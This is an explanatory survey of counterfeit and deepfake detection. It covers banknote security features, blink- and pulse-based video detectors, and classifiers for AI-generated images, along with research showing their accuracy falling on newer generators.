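A security feature works only if someone looks at it. De Heij concludes that the public is unwilling to check notes in everyday life. People receive only one or two a day and rarely come across a fake, while a retailer receives about 120 a day and has less than two seconds for each. Mitchell, in *Banknote Security*, reports a Dutch survey in which 75% of people knew that notes had a watermark but only 5% knew what it showed. The 70% who knew about the watermark but not its image would be poorly prepared for something like the bleached $5 note, which had a real watermark of the wrong president.

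Some counterfeiters do not try to imitate the security features, and Germany's central bank reported a marked increase in such fakes in 2020. The ECB now describes most counterfeit euros as easy to detect because they have no security features or only very poor imitations. It means this to be reassuring, but people accepted many of those notes before a bank or a machine caught them.

In *Verifying versus falsifying bank notes* (1998), Rudolf van Renesse found that people tend to accept a note unless something about it seems wrong, instead of looking for a feature that would show it to be genuine. This is a problem for central banks, which mostly design and advertise features as evidence that a note is genuine.

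*Does banknote quality affect counterfeit detection?* (van der Horst, Eschelbach and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in Germany and the Netherlands in which 250 consumers and 261 cashiers each checked 200 notes, 20 of them counterfeits from circulation. The participants sorted the notes by hand in five stacks of 40, knowing that each stack contained at least one fake.

| | True positive rate | False positive rate |
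|---|---|---|
| Consumers | 79% | 8.3% |
| Cashiers | 88% | 4.8% |

Participants called 14.7% of brand-new genuine notes counterfeit, compared with 6.5% of genuine notes overall. The researchers had the impression that this was mainly because of how the new notes felt. Fresh notes should be crisp, but the crispness was unusual, and people took it as a fault. About 7% of consumers checked the signature, which isn't a security feature, and often became confused when they found different signatures on the notes, which were those of three ECB presidents.

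Half the participants received cleaner sets of notes than the others. Cashiers caught more fakes in the cleaner sets, but they also rejected more genuine notes. They were no better at telling the two apart, just more suspicious, which is like lowering a classifier's threshold for flagging fakes.

These results fit van Renesse's finding only in part. More than half the consumers said they had checked the watermark, and more than four in ten said they had checked the hologram, both of which can provide positive evidence. Participants who checked more features also caught more fakes, from under 80% for those who checked the fewest to almost 100% for those who checked the most. Some of that difference may come from experience or interest. But practice alone, even without feedback, raised the chance of catching a given fake by about 19 percentage points between the first stack and the fifth.

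Everyday checking is harder because fakes are much rarer than in the experiment, where one note in ten was counterfeit. If a cashier with the average rates from the test checked a million notes, 14 of them fake, the cashier would catch about 12 of the fakes and reject about 48,000 genuine notes. Real cashiers expect nearly every note to be good and need a stronger reason to object, so they reject fewer genuine notes but also miss more fakes. Only 14% of the consumers in the study had checked a note for authenticity in the previous six months.

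De Heij suggests designing banknotes for people who aren't deliberately checking them. Some features, which de Heij calls triggers, are meant to make a bad copy feel or look wrong to someone who is only counting change. They include unusual paper tints, grays and bright colors that standard printing inks can't match. A person who notices that the color is off can then hold the note up to the light and look for the watermark.

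## Blinking and pulse as signs of a real face

People blink without thinking about it, and each heartbeat slightly changes the color of their skin. A detector can look for both signs in a video. But if forgers learn to imitate them, nobody can redesign the human face to provide new ones, the way a central bank can replace a watermark that has been copied.

### Deepfakes that rarely blinked

In early 2018 a program called DeepFake made it easy to replace one person's face in a video with another's. It learned what the new face looked like from a large collection of photographs, but few of them showed closed eyes, so it had few examples of them to learn from. That June, *In Ictu Oculi*, by Li, Chang and Lyu, estimated that a photograph taken at a random moment had about a 7.5% chance of catching a blink. The share among photographs online is lower, because people seldom keep pictures of themselves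 blinking.

Li and colleagues built a detector that found the face in each frame, straightened it and cropped the image to the eyes. A neural network then judged whether the eyes were open or closed, taking earlier frames into account because eyes that have just blinked will probably stay open for the next few frames. The detector counted a blink if the eyes closed for fewer than seven frames (just under a quarter of a second).

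The network recognized closed eyes with an AUC of 0.99 on ten videos containing 32 blinks. The researchers then ran it on 49 interviews and talks from the web and 49 fakes they had made with DeepFake. It counted 34.1 blinks a minute in the real videos and 3.4 in the fakes. Every fake fell below 10 blinks a minute, which the researchers took as a normal average. They didn't report how many real videos also fell below it, so the false positive rate is unknown. The clips lasted only about ten seconds, in which a person blinking at the normal rate would blink once or twice.

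Li and colleagues called blinking "a relatively easy cue" and warned that skilled forgers could add it by editing the video or training on more data. A few weeks after their draft went online, the team received anonymous emails with links to YouTube deepfakes that blinked more normally, according to a Wired story quoted in Schneier on Security's *Detecting Fake Videos* (2018). The forgers seem to have learned from the draft, as nineteenth-century counterfeiters were suspected of learning from published lists of fakes. But the story gives no blink counts for the new videos, and their makers may have been using better training pictures before they heard of the draft.

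In 2019 Lyu wrote in The Conversation that the latest deepfakes had adapted. *Detecting Deepfake Videos* (2020) reports 2.2 blinks per ten seconds in one collection of fakes, compared with 4.8 in the real videos. The rate for the fakes is about 13 blinks a minute, so the average fake in that collection would have passed the 2018 benchmark of 10.

Blinking still helps a little in telling deepfakes from real videos. *Physiological and morphometric biomarkers for synthetic media detection* (2026) reported abnormal blinking in 39% of deepfakes and 15% of authentic videos. But if 10 videos in 1,000 were fake, flagging every video with abnormal blinking would catch about 4 of the fakes and wrongly flag about 149 real videos.

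### Reading a pulse from video

The June 2018 draft of *In Ictu Oculi* named breathing and pulse as other signs that the makers of fakes often overlooked. Pulse looked more promising than blinking because viewers can't see a pulse, so a fake without one would look no worse.

Each heartbeat pushes extra blood into the small vessels of the skin. Blood absorbs more light than the tissue around it, so the skin briefly reflects less. *rePPG*, a 2026 paper on pulse signals in video, explains that an ordinary color camera records this as tiny, regular changes in the skin's pixels. Software can average the color of the whole face in each frame, which cancels out much of the random noise in single pixels. It then tracks that average over time and looks for the strongest rhythm between about 0.7 and 3 cycles a second, or 42 to 180 beats a minute. Health researchers use this technique, called remote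 photoplethysmography, to measure heart rate through a webcam.

Several groups built deepfake detectors on this technique around 2020. FakeCatcher took color signals from three areas of the face, arranged them into maps and trained a classifier on the maps. DeepFakesON-Phys adapted a network designed to estimate heart rate and reported an AUC of 0.999 on Celeb-DF, a collection of face swaps. These groups argued that generators are trained to make convincing pictures, which doesn't require reproducing a pulse.

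An early result from FakeCatcher didn't fit this argument. Color changes between 4.68 and 15 cycles a second separated real from fake videos better than changes in the range of human heart rates. Even 4.68 cycles a second corresponds to about 280 beats a minute.

### The 2025 heartbeat study

Seibold, Wisotzky and colleagues (2025), in *High-quality deepfakes have a heart!*, tested whether deepfakes really lack a pulse. The researchers, from the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute and Humboldt University in Berlin, filmed 12 people talking and reading in an evenly lit studio. For some participants, they also recorded an electrocardiogram and readings from a pulse sensor on the skin. They then made 858 deepfakes by swapping faces between the recordings, training a separate network for each pair of people. They made another 32 with DeepFaceLive, an open-source real-time face-swapping tool.

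Each fake had a driving video, the real footage that supplied its head movements and expressions. To measure the pulse, the researchers' software moved each part of the face to a fixed position in every frame, so that head movements would not register as color changes. It also subtracted any rhythm that appeared in the background, since that could not come from a pulse. One recording had a background flicker at about 150 cycles a minute, which a cruder method could have reported as a fast pulse.

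The fakes had a pulse close to that of the person in the driving video. The software's estimates differed from that person's measured heart rate by an average of 1.80 beats a minute in the genuine videos, 1.85 in the researchers' own face swaps and 3.24 in the DeepFaceLive fakes. The fakes' estimated heart rate also tended to rise and fall with the one in the driving video, with a median correlation of 0.55 for the researchers' own fakes and 0.89 for DeepFaceLive, where 1 would be a perfect match. The institute's press summary, *Deepfakes Now Have a Heartbeat* (Fraunhofer HHI, 2025), overstates this by saying that the patterns "matched exactly".

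These fakes picked up a pulse from the driving video, although nobody had tried to give them one. Peter Eisert, one of the researchers, explained in Dijkstra (2025), *Deepfakes now come with a realistic heartbeat, making them harder to unmask*, that small variations in the real person's skin tone carry over to the fake along with the facial movements. A generator that copies the driving video more faithfully will also copy more of these variations.

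It's less clear that pulse ever worked as well as its supporters thought. Seibold and colleagues also found plausible heart rates in most of the fakes they examined from KoDF, a 2021 collection. They note that much of the earlier research used low-quality video, so compression may have hidden a pulse in some older fakes. They measured heart rates but didn't rerun detectors such as FakeCatcher, so their study doesn't show how much those detectors' accuracy fell.

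Yang, Ouzar and Boubchir (2026), in *Beyond Ambiguous Visual Cues*, found that face swaps preserved less of the pulse. They used lower-resolution recordings of 81 people who had worn pulse sensors. The average error in estimated heart rate was 3.13 beats a minute in the real videos and 5.70 in the face swaps. It rose to 12.51 in fakes made by motion transfer, which animates one person's face with the movements from another person's video.

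Yang and colleagues take the last figure as a sign that motion transfer badly disrupts the pulse. But they had no pulse recordings for the people who supplied the movements, so they compared each of these fakes with the pulse of the person whose face it showed. A fake that perfectly reproduced the pulse of the person who supplied the movements would have scored badly. Their own detector, which combines features from a pulse-reading network with facial movements, had an AUC of 0.928 on the face swaps and 0.968 on motion transfer.

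### Blood flow across the face

Eisert's group thinks detectors can still identify deepfakes from blood flow if they look at where in the face the blood flows. Eisert told BBC Science Focus that blood spreads across the face with a small time lag, which software can detect in genuine footage. A detector that averages the whole face into one signal loses this pattern. In a preliminary test, the group trained a classifier on maps of local blood flow from some of its videos and got an AUC of 0.874, which means the classifier scores a random real video as more suspicious than a random fake about one time in eight.

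According to Computer Weekly's *Dutch researchers use heartbeat detection to unmask deepfakes*, researchers at the Netherlands Forensic Institute (NFI), who are working on the same idea, measured color changes at 79 points on the face. The changes matched readings from heart monitors and smartwatches, even with movement and in low light. This is good evidence that the measurement works on real people, but it doesn't show how many fakes the method would catch.

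In that July 2025 interview, Zeno Geradts of the NFI said he expected to publish the research within six months and that investigators could not use the method until then. In September the institute was still looking for a student to study when pulse detection works and how much of the original pulse survives a face swap, according to the project description from CLHC, a forensic science center in Amsterdam. The institute's annual report for 2025 lists 13 publications by Geradts, and none has a title about blood flow (NFI, 2026).

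The 2026 biomarkers paper also compared the timing of the pulse in different parts of the face. Its figures imply that the timing was abnormal in about 35% of deepfakes and 15% of authentic videos, so pulse timing is about as weak a sign as blinking.

### Faces animated from a single photograph

Talking-face generators animate one still photograph to match a recording of speech. They use no driving video, so the fake cannot carry over a real person's pulse from one. If pulse detectors work for the reason their designers gave, they should do best on these fakes.

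*PulseGuard* (Harraq and Aldwairi, 2026) tested the detector DeepFakesON-Phys on fakes from seven talking-face generators and reported an AUC of 0.576, not much better than guessing. For one generator, SadTalker, the AUC was 0.384, so the detector usually scored real videos as more likely to be fake than the actual fakes. Harraq and Aldwairi thought the detector's face-finding software might be partly responsible, but a later test with better face-finding software gave an AUC of 0.548.

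That later test appears in Harraq and Aldwairi's *Pulse or Provenance?* (2026), which examines what pulse-based detectors actually respond to. Harraq and Aldwairi trained small classifiers on how the color of a video changed over time and then varied what the classifiers received:

| Signal from real videos and talking-face fakes | AUC |
|---|---|
| Average color of the face | 0.998 |
| Average color of the background | 0.998 |
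| Face, only 0.7–4 cycles a second (the heart-rate range) | 0.943 |
| Face, only 4–12 cycles a second | 0.992 |
| Face, with the frames in random order | 0.521 |
| Face, through a network built to read pulse | 0.869 |

The background of a video has no pulse, but its color signals were as useful for detecting fakes as those from the face. The network that was best at reading a pulse was worse at spotting fakes than a plain average of color. The classifiers were mostly responding to a rapid flicker between frames. When Harraq and Aldwairi added an artificial pulse to the color signals from the fakes, only 2.5% passed as real, compared with 2.0% before. When they filtered out everything faster than 8 cycles a second, 97% passed.

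Some of the flicker seems to come from animating a still picture. Harraq and Aldwairi used two generators to recreate each of 199 real videos from its first frame. Classifiers distinguished the recreations from the originals with AUCs between 0.77 and 0.93. When one of the generators instead rebuilt each frame from itself, the AUC was only 0.58. The researchers suggest that a generator working from a still makes small color errors in each frame, and nothing keeps those errors consistent from one frame to the next.

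The "pulse" detectors in these experiments were therefore artifact-based and not very dependable. When the researchers gave the face-color classifier real videos from a different collection, it labeled 99.1% of them fake, because it had largely learned to recognize the source of its training videos. The experiments used color averaged over large areas, so they don't show whether the finer pattern of blood flow would expose a talking-face fake.

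### Deliberate correction and general improvement

A sign can stop working because someone learns about it and corrects their fakes. The emails to Lyu's team suggest that this happened with blinking, at least in part. It could happen with pulse too. Seibold and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by two of FakeCatcher's developers on generating faces with a pulse, and the method in *rePPG* writes a pulse signal into video. People at a conference warned Geradts that future generators might train on heartbeat signals. Keeping a sign secret can delay such corrections, which is why central banks don't announce all their security features.

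Keeping a detection method secret doesn't help when general improvements in generation remove the sign it relies on. The people who made the Berlin deepfakes wanted good face swaps, and the swaps carried over a pulse from the driving video without anyone needing to know that detectors checked for one. Not every improvement will have this effect. A talking-face generator has no driving video to copy a pulse from, and it can produce a convincing picture without a pulse.

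The flicker that Harraq and Aldwairi found is vulnerable in the same way. In their tests, the face-color classifier had an AUC of at least 0.945 on six of the eight face-swap methods in an expanded version of Celeb-DF, but only 0.604 on the original Celeb-DF fakes. Li and Lyu, who had worked on the blinking detector, helped create those fakes with a process designed to reduce flicker.

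## Classifiers trained on traces left by image generators

The "pulse" detectors that Harraq and Aldwairi studied had learned to rely on a flicker that nobody had specified. Developers of most detectors of AI-made images deliberately let the network learn its own signs instead of choosing one, such as blinking. The learned signs may be too faint for people to see.

### How enlarging an image leaves a pattern

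A generator usually starts from something much smaller than the finished picture. *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2020) examines a version of the face generator StyleGAN that turns 100 numbers into an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. It builds a coarse grid and enlarges it several times, typically doubling its width and height each time.

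Each doubling leaves gaps between the original pixels. Suppose a row of the small grid has the brightness values 10, 30, 10, 30. If the generator fills each gap with the average of its neighbors, the row becomes 10, 20, 30, 20, 10, 20, 30. The original values still vary, but the new ones are all 20. With less regular values, the averaged pixels still tend to vary less than the original ones, which creates a slight pattern that repeats every two pixels. Later layers of the network adjust the result without fully removing this pattern. The next doubling stretches it to repeat every four pixels and adds a new two-pixel pattern.

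Researchers can find such patterns with frequency analysis, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Long, low-frequency waves capture gradual changes, such as the shading of a sky, and short, high-frequency waves capture edges and fine texture. In photographs, doubling the frequency cuts the power of the waves to about a quarter. A pattern that repeats every two or four pixels adds power at particular frequencies, creating peaks above this smooth slope. Averaging over thousands of images makes the peaks clearer because the pattern stays the same while the content varies.

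Frank and colleagues found grid-like patterns of this kind in the output of several generators. To test the cause, they trained StyleGAN three times on pictures of bedrooms, changing only how it filled the gaps. Blending neighboring pixels left weaker traces than copying the nearest one. The traces were still useful for detection. On StyleGAN faces, a simple linear classifier working from the pixels got about 76% accuracy, but the same kind of classifier working from the frequencies could separate real from fake completely.

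The bedroom experiment also shows how easily this evidence could fade. A developer who chose a smoother method to get better pictures would weaken the peaks without thinking about detectors.

### A detector trained on one generator

All the generators in that study were GANs, or generative adversarial networks, which learn by competing against a discriminator. Researchers had repeatedly found that a classifier trained on images from one GAN did badly on images from others, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) got a much better result with a standard image classifier in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*. They trained it on 720,000 images, half real and half from a single GAN called ProGAN, and tested it on images from ten other image-making systems.

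The researchers used average precision, which, like AUC, measures only how well a detector ranks fakes above real images. Guessing would score 50% and a perfect detector 100%. One version of the classifier scored 99.6% on StyleGAN, 93.5% on CycleGAN and 84.5% on BigGAN. It did worst, at 70.5%, on a network that sharpens low-resolution photographs. StyleGAN2 came out after the researchers had written their first draft, and the classifier scored 99.1% on it without retraining.

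Blurring and compressing some of the training images raised the score on BigGAN from 72.2% to 88.2%, even though the test images were neither blurred nor compressed. Training on more kinds of subject also raised the average score across the generators, from 81.3% with two kinds to 91.4% with 16, but going up to 20 brought no further gain.

Wang and colleagues put "for now" in the title because they expected the classifier to work on future generators only if those had "similar underlying building blocks". They also pointed out that a forger needs only one image to get past the detector and can keep generating until one does.

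### What changed with diffusion models

Diffusion models, which are built differently from GANs, became the leading way to generate images from text in 2022. In *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models*, Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022) looked for traces left by both kinds of generator. They filtered out the visible content of 1,000 images per generator, averaged what remained and analyzed its frequencies. They found strong peaks for every GAN they examined and for the diffusion models GLIDE, Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion, but much weaker peaks for two other diffusion models, ADM and DALL-E 2.

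Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion leave traces similar to a GAN's, probably because they generate a small, compressed version of the picture and then enlarge it with a decoder. The difference in traces is therefore not simply one between GANs and diffusion models.

Corvi and colleagues then tested Wang's detector, along with a stronger 2021 detector that preserves more fine detail in its first layer. Both had trained only on ProGAN. The researchers cropped, shrank and compressed all the images, as social media platforms do:

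| Generator | Wang detector: accuracy | Wang detector: AUC | 2021 detector: accuracy | 2021 detector: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN | 99.7% | 1.00 | 99.9% | 1.00 |
| StyleGAN2 | 54.8% | 0.85 | 63.3% | 0.95 |
| Stable Diffusion | 50.7% | 0.73 | 58.1% | 0.94 |
| ADM | 50.3% | 0.68 | 50.6% | 0.77 |
| DALL-E 2 | 50.0% | 0.45 | 50.0% | 0.64 |

On Stable Diffusion, the 2021 detector still scored most fakes above most real images, but nearly all the fakes scored below the 0.5 threshold and were classified as real. Moving the threshold can fix that. When Corvi and colleagues combined two detectors and recalibrated them with just two real and two fake images per generator, average accuracy rose from 64.5% (chance is 50%) to 87.8%. Accuracy on DALL-E 2 reached only 66.9%, because the detectors' scores barely separated its images from real ones. StyleGAN2's low accuracy also shows that the 2019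 results depended on a measure that ignores the threshold.

Training a detector on images from one diffusion model helped it detect images from closely related models. A detector trained on Latent Diffusion images got 99.7% accuracy on Stable Diffusion but 50.4% on DALL-E 2.

Classifiers transfer better from diffusion models to GANs than from GANs to diffusion models. *Towards the Detection of Diffusion Model Deepfakes* (2022) compared detectors at a false positive rate of 1%. Those trained on GANs caught 26% of diffusion images, while those trained on diffusion models caught 94% of GAN images. The suggested reason is that GAN traces are so prominent that a classifier learns little else, whereas one trained on diffusion images has to learn fainter traces that GAN images also contain. A detector trained on current generators may therefore be good at recognizing images from older ones, but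 this is less useful than recognizing images from newer ones.

### Shortcuts in the training data

A classifier trained to tell real images from fakes may instead learn to tell file formats apart, which researchers call a shortcut. Generator traces are faint, but JPEG compression leaves marks across the whole picture, so the format can be easier to learn.

In *BIAS-ID*, Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026) deliberately introduced a compression bias into a classifier's training data. They trained the same classifier three times on photographs and matching fakes from the generator Flux, with scores running from 0 for real to 1 for fake. When they compressed only the real training images, the classifier learned to treat compression as a sign of a real photograph. Compressing the test images then lowered its average score by 0.57 for fakes and 0.49 for real photographs. When they compressed only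 the fake training images, compressing the test images raised the scores instead, and when they compressed both kinds at random, the scores barely changed. A forger could get past the first classifier by saving a fake as a JPEG, and the same classifier might label a photographer's uncompressed original as AI-generated.

Ricker and colleagues also tested how six published detectors responded to enlarging, shrinking, rotation, conversion to grayscale and two kinds of compression. All six showed some bias, and rotation affected every one. Accuracy alone can hide this bias. Compression pushed one detector's scores towards "real" for all images, yet the detector's accuracy on one pair of datasets went up.

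Detectors also commonly learn accidental shortcuts. Ricker and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the real and fake images in GenImage, a widely used training collection, differed in format and size, and that detectors learned to use both differences. Other researchers found similar problems in the collection that Wang and colleagues released. Corvi and colleagues' results include a likely example. Wang's detector had an AUC of 0.86 on DALL-E 2 when the fakes were uncompressed and the real images were JPEGs, but 0.45 after the researchers resized and compressed all the images. Resizing may have destroyed some traces left by the generator, but much of the original score probably came from the difference in format.

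### How much a benchmark score proves

In *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how well a detector could do with almost no special design. They took general-purpose networks trained on large amounts of ordinary images, video or speech, without real-or-fake labels, and left them unchanged. They trained only a linear classifier on top, which takes a weighted sum of the network's features.

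This nearly matched the specialized detectors. On a video benchmark, its AUC was 0.885, against 0.898 for the best published detector. On deepfake faces, its AUC was 0.797, against 0.830 for the best detector, and it beat the other seven detectors in the comparison. On a standard test of synthetic speech, its error rate was 4.8%, against 4.0% for the best single system.

Pagon and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks mostly reward general understanding of images, video and sound rather than forensic skill. The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because general-purpose features may well include genuine generator traces, and the test doesn't identify which features the linear classifier used. Effort and ForgeLens, the specialized detectors that beat it on video, are also built on general-purpose networks, so the small gap isn't surprising. Still, a good score on one of these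 benchmarks is weak evidence that a detector's elaborate design detects anything a simple classifier would miss.

In the audit, generators were also easier to catch when their output was closer to the training fakes than to the real images, as measured by the network's features. A benchmark can therefore include dozens of generators and still mostly test detectors on fakes that resemble those in training.

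### The test on 291 generators

People who download a free detector generally use it without retraining it. *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, February 2026) tested 23 versions of 16 detectors this way, with a fixed threshold of 0.5, on 12 datasets containing images from 291 generators.

Average accuracy ranged from 37.5% for a version of Wang's detector to 75.0% for Community-Forensics. Rankings varied widely between datasets, and SAFE scored 99.8% on one and 3.2% on another.

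Accuracy varied just as much by generator. Averaged across all detectors, it was 87% on ProGAN and 73% on an early Stable Diffusion, but between 18% and 30% on the recent commercial generators Flux Dev, Firefly v4 and Midjourney v7. Guessing would get 50% on an even mix of real and fake images, so these low figures are probably true positive rates, measured only on fakes. If so, the average detector missed at least 70% of the fakes from these three generators.

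Average accuracy fell from about 79% on generators released in 2020 and 2021 to about 38% on those released in 2024. The fall was uneven, and a few detectors still got nearly perfect scores on many recent generators.

There are reasons not to rely too heavily on the exact numbers. Four of the researchers listed affiliations with Scam.ai, a detection company that could benefit from the finding that free detectors do badly. The paper is also inconsistent in places, including on the best detector's average, which one table gives as 78.0%. Some of the failures came from the fixed threshold, since certain detectors ranked images well (with an AUC above 0.8) but classified less than half of them correctly. Ren and colleagues tested no proprietary detectors. But a decline of about 40 percentage points is too large for small inconsistencies to explain, and it fits what Corvi and colleagues found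 four years earlier.

### More varied training data

If a classifier recognizes fakes that resemble its training examples, training it on more varied examples should help. Ren and colleagues' results support this. Community-Forensics, a detector trained on images from many sources, did best overall. Three versions of another detector, AIDE, differed only in their training data. On a dataset covering more than 40 generators, the version trained on ProGAN images got 4.7% accuracy, while the one trained on GenImage's wider range of generators got 53.5%.

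Even with this variety, Community-Forensics scored only 35% to 42% on the newest commercial generators. It also combines five models, so running it on large numbers of images takes a lot of compute.

Developers can also match the real and fake training images more closely by having a generator reconstruct real photographs, so that each fake has the same subject and much the same format as its original. This removes many shortcuts that a detector could otherwise learn. In Ricker and colleagues' tests, B-Free, a detector trained partly this way, gave stable scores under light and moderate JPEG compression, although shrinking the images still affected it.

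### Modeling real images

Liu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Artifacts*, argue that detectors should learn what real images look like, because cameras and the laws of optics change less than generators do. Heath makes a similar case for studying genuine banknotes. Their method, REM, converts a real photograph into a compact set of numbers, adds a little random noise to some of them and turns the result back into a picture. The copy looks real but has slight flaws. A classifier then learns to separate originals from copies, which draws a tight boundary around the real images. Further training keeps its results consistent when images are compressed or edited.

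Liu and colleagues tested REM on 7,000 real images and 7,000 fakes from recent generators, including Nano Banana and Seedream 4.0. They then repeated the test after passing the images through chains of uploads, downloads, filters, stickers and screenshots:

| | Clean images | After sharing and editing |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 87.9% | 83.0% |
| False positive rate | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Average accuracy on real and fake images | 91.3% | 84.2% |

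The best competing detector's average accuracy fell from 88.8% to 65.8%, and all the other competing detectors ended up between 50% and 58%. Training REM took 30 minutes on four high-end graphics processors and didn't require collecting fakes from different generators.

Much of the advantage came from DINOv3, the general-purpose network underlying REM. The same network trained on reconstructed photographs from an earlier project got 91.0% on the clean images, almost the same as REM, and 77.3% on the altered ones. REM therefore mainly made the detector more resistant to editing. The method still depends partly on artifacts, because the slightly altered copies carry traces of the software that made them, and many generators use similar software to produce their final image.

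The false positive rate is the larger practical problem. If 10 of 1,000 shared and edited files were fake, REM would catch about 8 of them and flag about 146 genuine images. Real photographs may follow stable physical laws when taken, but people and platforms keep altering them afterwards.

### Regular retraining

A developer can also keep updating a detector as it goes out of date. AI-GenBench, a benchmark of 36 generators released between 2017 and 2024, measures how well that works. It arranges the generators by release date in groups of four. At each step, a detector trains on every group released so far and is then tested on the next one.

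Pellegrini, Pandolfini and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors*, used this protocol to compare ways of updating. Two of the researchers work at IdentifAI, a detection company. Retraining on everything gave the best results but became more expensive with each new group. Training only on the newest group was much cheaper, but the detectors partly forgot the older generators. The compromise was to keep all of a group's images at first, then half of them at the next step, then a third, and so on. The table gives average AUCs for a large network, DINOv2, and a smaller one, ResNet-50:

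| Training data at each update | DINOv2: next four generators | DINOv2: earlier generators | ResNet-50: next four generators | ResNet-50: earlier generators | Average training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything so far | 0.946 | 0.993 | 0.851 | 0.920 | 100% |
| Newest group only | 0.917 | 0.962 | 0.803 | 0.821 | 23% |
| Newest group and a shrinking share of older ones | 0.934 | 0.987 | 0.834 | 0.896 | 43% |

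Pellegrini and colleagues improved results further by compressing the training images up to three times, to imitate repeated sharing, and going through the data four times instead of once. With both changes and full retraining, DINOv2 had an average AUC of 0.974 on the next four generators.

That looks far better than Ren and colleagues' results, but the tests differ in ways that favor retraining. These detectors had been trained on every earlier group in the benchmark, so each was tested only a short step into the future. AUC also leaves out the choice of threshold, which caused some of the failures on the 291 generators. An average over many steps can hide a bad result at one of them, and the study that introduced this kind of chronological test found a significant drop when generator design changed in a major way, as it did with diffusion. All the images also came from known generators,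 and fakes found on the public internet tend to be harder to detect.

Retraining a classifier, like issuing a new edition of a nineteenth-century counterfeit detector, requires examples of new fakes, although a classifier can also catch many fakes that nobody has listed yet. Each update in the benchmark used 16,000 new fakes with reliable labels. A classifier's developers can easily collect that many from a public generator a few weeks after its release, but they may have no examples from a private or modified one.

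## How detectors have performed on newer fakes

A detector stays the same until somebody retrains it, while the images people post come from newer and newer generators. Researchers can measure the effect by running an unchanged detector on fakes from different years, or by comparing its scores on an old test set and a new one.

### Three years of images from X

The longest record comes from Community Notes, the system on X in which users write notes on misleading posts and other users rate the notes. For *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) built the CONVEX dataset from notes written between January 2021 and January 2026. They kept the notes that referred to a picture or video and downloaded the posts, which gave them 66,135 image entries and 86,131 video entries.

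They then sorted the entries into AI-generated, edited and miscaptioned media (real media in a misleading context). They labeled each entry once by searching the note for phrases such as "AI-generated", and once by giving the post, picture and note to Gemma 3, a general-purpose model that processes images and text. If the two labels disagreed, they ran Gemma again with the keyword label as a hint and used the majority label. The researchers also checked by hand 100 of the images labeled AI-generated and agreed with 91% of the labels.

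For the test they took all 10,866 AI-generated images from 2023 to 2025 and an equal number of miscaptioned ones from the same years to serve as real images. They ran three specialist detectors and three general-purpose models without retraining them, and grouped the results by half-year. The paper gives these figures for four of the six:

| | True positive rate, early 2023 | True positive rate, late 2025 | False positive rate, all three years |
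|---|---|---|---|
| RINE (specialist) | 74.7% | 39.3% | 30.5% |
| B-Free (specialist) | 70.7% | 41.7% | 27.8% |
| Gemma 3 (general-purpose) | 82.2% | 62.2% | 31.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (general-purpose) | 61.1% | 45.7% | 21.2% |

The false positive rates stayed roughly stable from one half-year to the next, while more of the AI images scored like real ones. If the detectors had become less likely to call any image fake, for example because X had started compressing all images more heavily, the false positive rates should have fallen along with the detection rates. By late 2025, RINE was flagging 39% of the AI images, not far above the roughly 31% of real images it flagged over the whole period. Its accuracy was 54%, little better than guessing.

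Gemma 3's scores may be slightly too high because it also helped label the images, although it received only the image during the test.

### Changing only the generator

The images in CONVEX came from whatever tools people used, so other things could have changed besides the generators. Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*. They trained five classifiers to tell human art from images made by Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion 2.1, then tested them on images from the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

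To keep the subjects similar, they took 10,000 human artworks that the classifiers had not trained on and used software to write a description of each. The new generator then made one picture from each description. Results for the best classifier, the second best and the worst were:

| Classifier | True positive rate, old generators | True positive rate, new generator | False positive rate, new test | AUC, new test |
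|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 99.7% | 56.8% | 0.2% | 0.97 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 97.3% | 55.6% | 2.7% | 0.93 |
| ResNet-18 | 92.9% | 41.9% | 8.2% | 0.80 |

As in CONVEX, the detectors missed more fakes without raising more false alarms. The human art in both tests came from the same collection, which makes the stable false positive rate less informative here but also makes the generator the most likely cause of the additional misses.

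The best classifier still ranked the new fakes well. As in some of Corvi and colleagues' tests, the main problem was the threshold, which Thakur and colleagues had set using older fakes. ResNet-18 also got worse at ranking; its AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.80.

The classifiers caught an average of 34% of the new fakes in the style of Realism but 76% of those in the style of ukiyo-e, Japanese prints with bold outlines and flat areas of color. The study tested only one new generator, so the fall in detection may be larger or smaller with others.

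### Fakes that people sent in for checking

In 2024, journalists and members of the public used TrueMedia.org, a free nonprofit service, to check media they found suspicious. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines these submissions with posts that X users had flagged to form a test set of 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images. The media came from 88 websites and included 52 languages.

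They tested three free detectors for each kind of media, first unchanged and then after further training ("fine-tuning") on 60% of the new material. They also tested 22 commercial models. The first three rows of this table are averages of the free detectors' AUCs, and the last row is the highest AUC among the leading commercial models:

| | Video | Audio | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free detectors on their original test data | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
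| Same detectors on the 2024 media | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Best commercial model | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

The paper summarizes the falls in detectors' scores as 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. The video figure looks too high, since the individual scores imply about 41%. Even a 45% fall left these detectors little better than guessing.

Fine-tuning recovered most of the loss for audio and some of it for video. It did little for images, perhaps because there were so few to train on. (The paper gives two scores for one fine-tuned image detector, and using the higher one would raise the average to 0.62.) The fine-tuned detectors were tested on media from the same year and sources as their training data, which is easier than detecting the next year's fakes.

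The audio scores need some caution because the commercial detectors were scored partly against labels based on their own output. When the labelers could not trace a recording to its source, they called it fake only if it had audible signs of being fake and at least two commercial detectors also classified it as fake.

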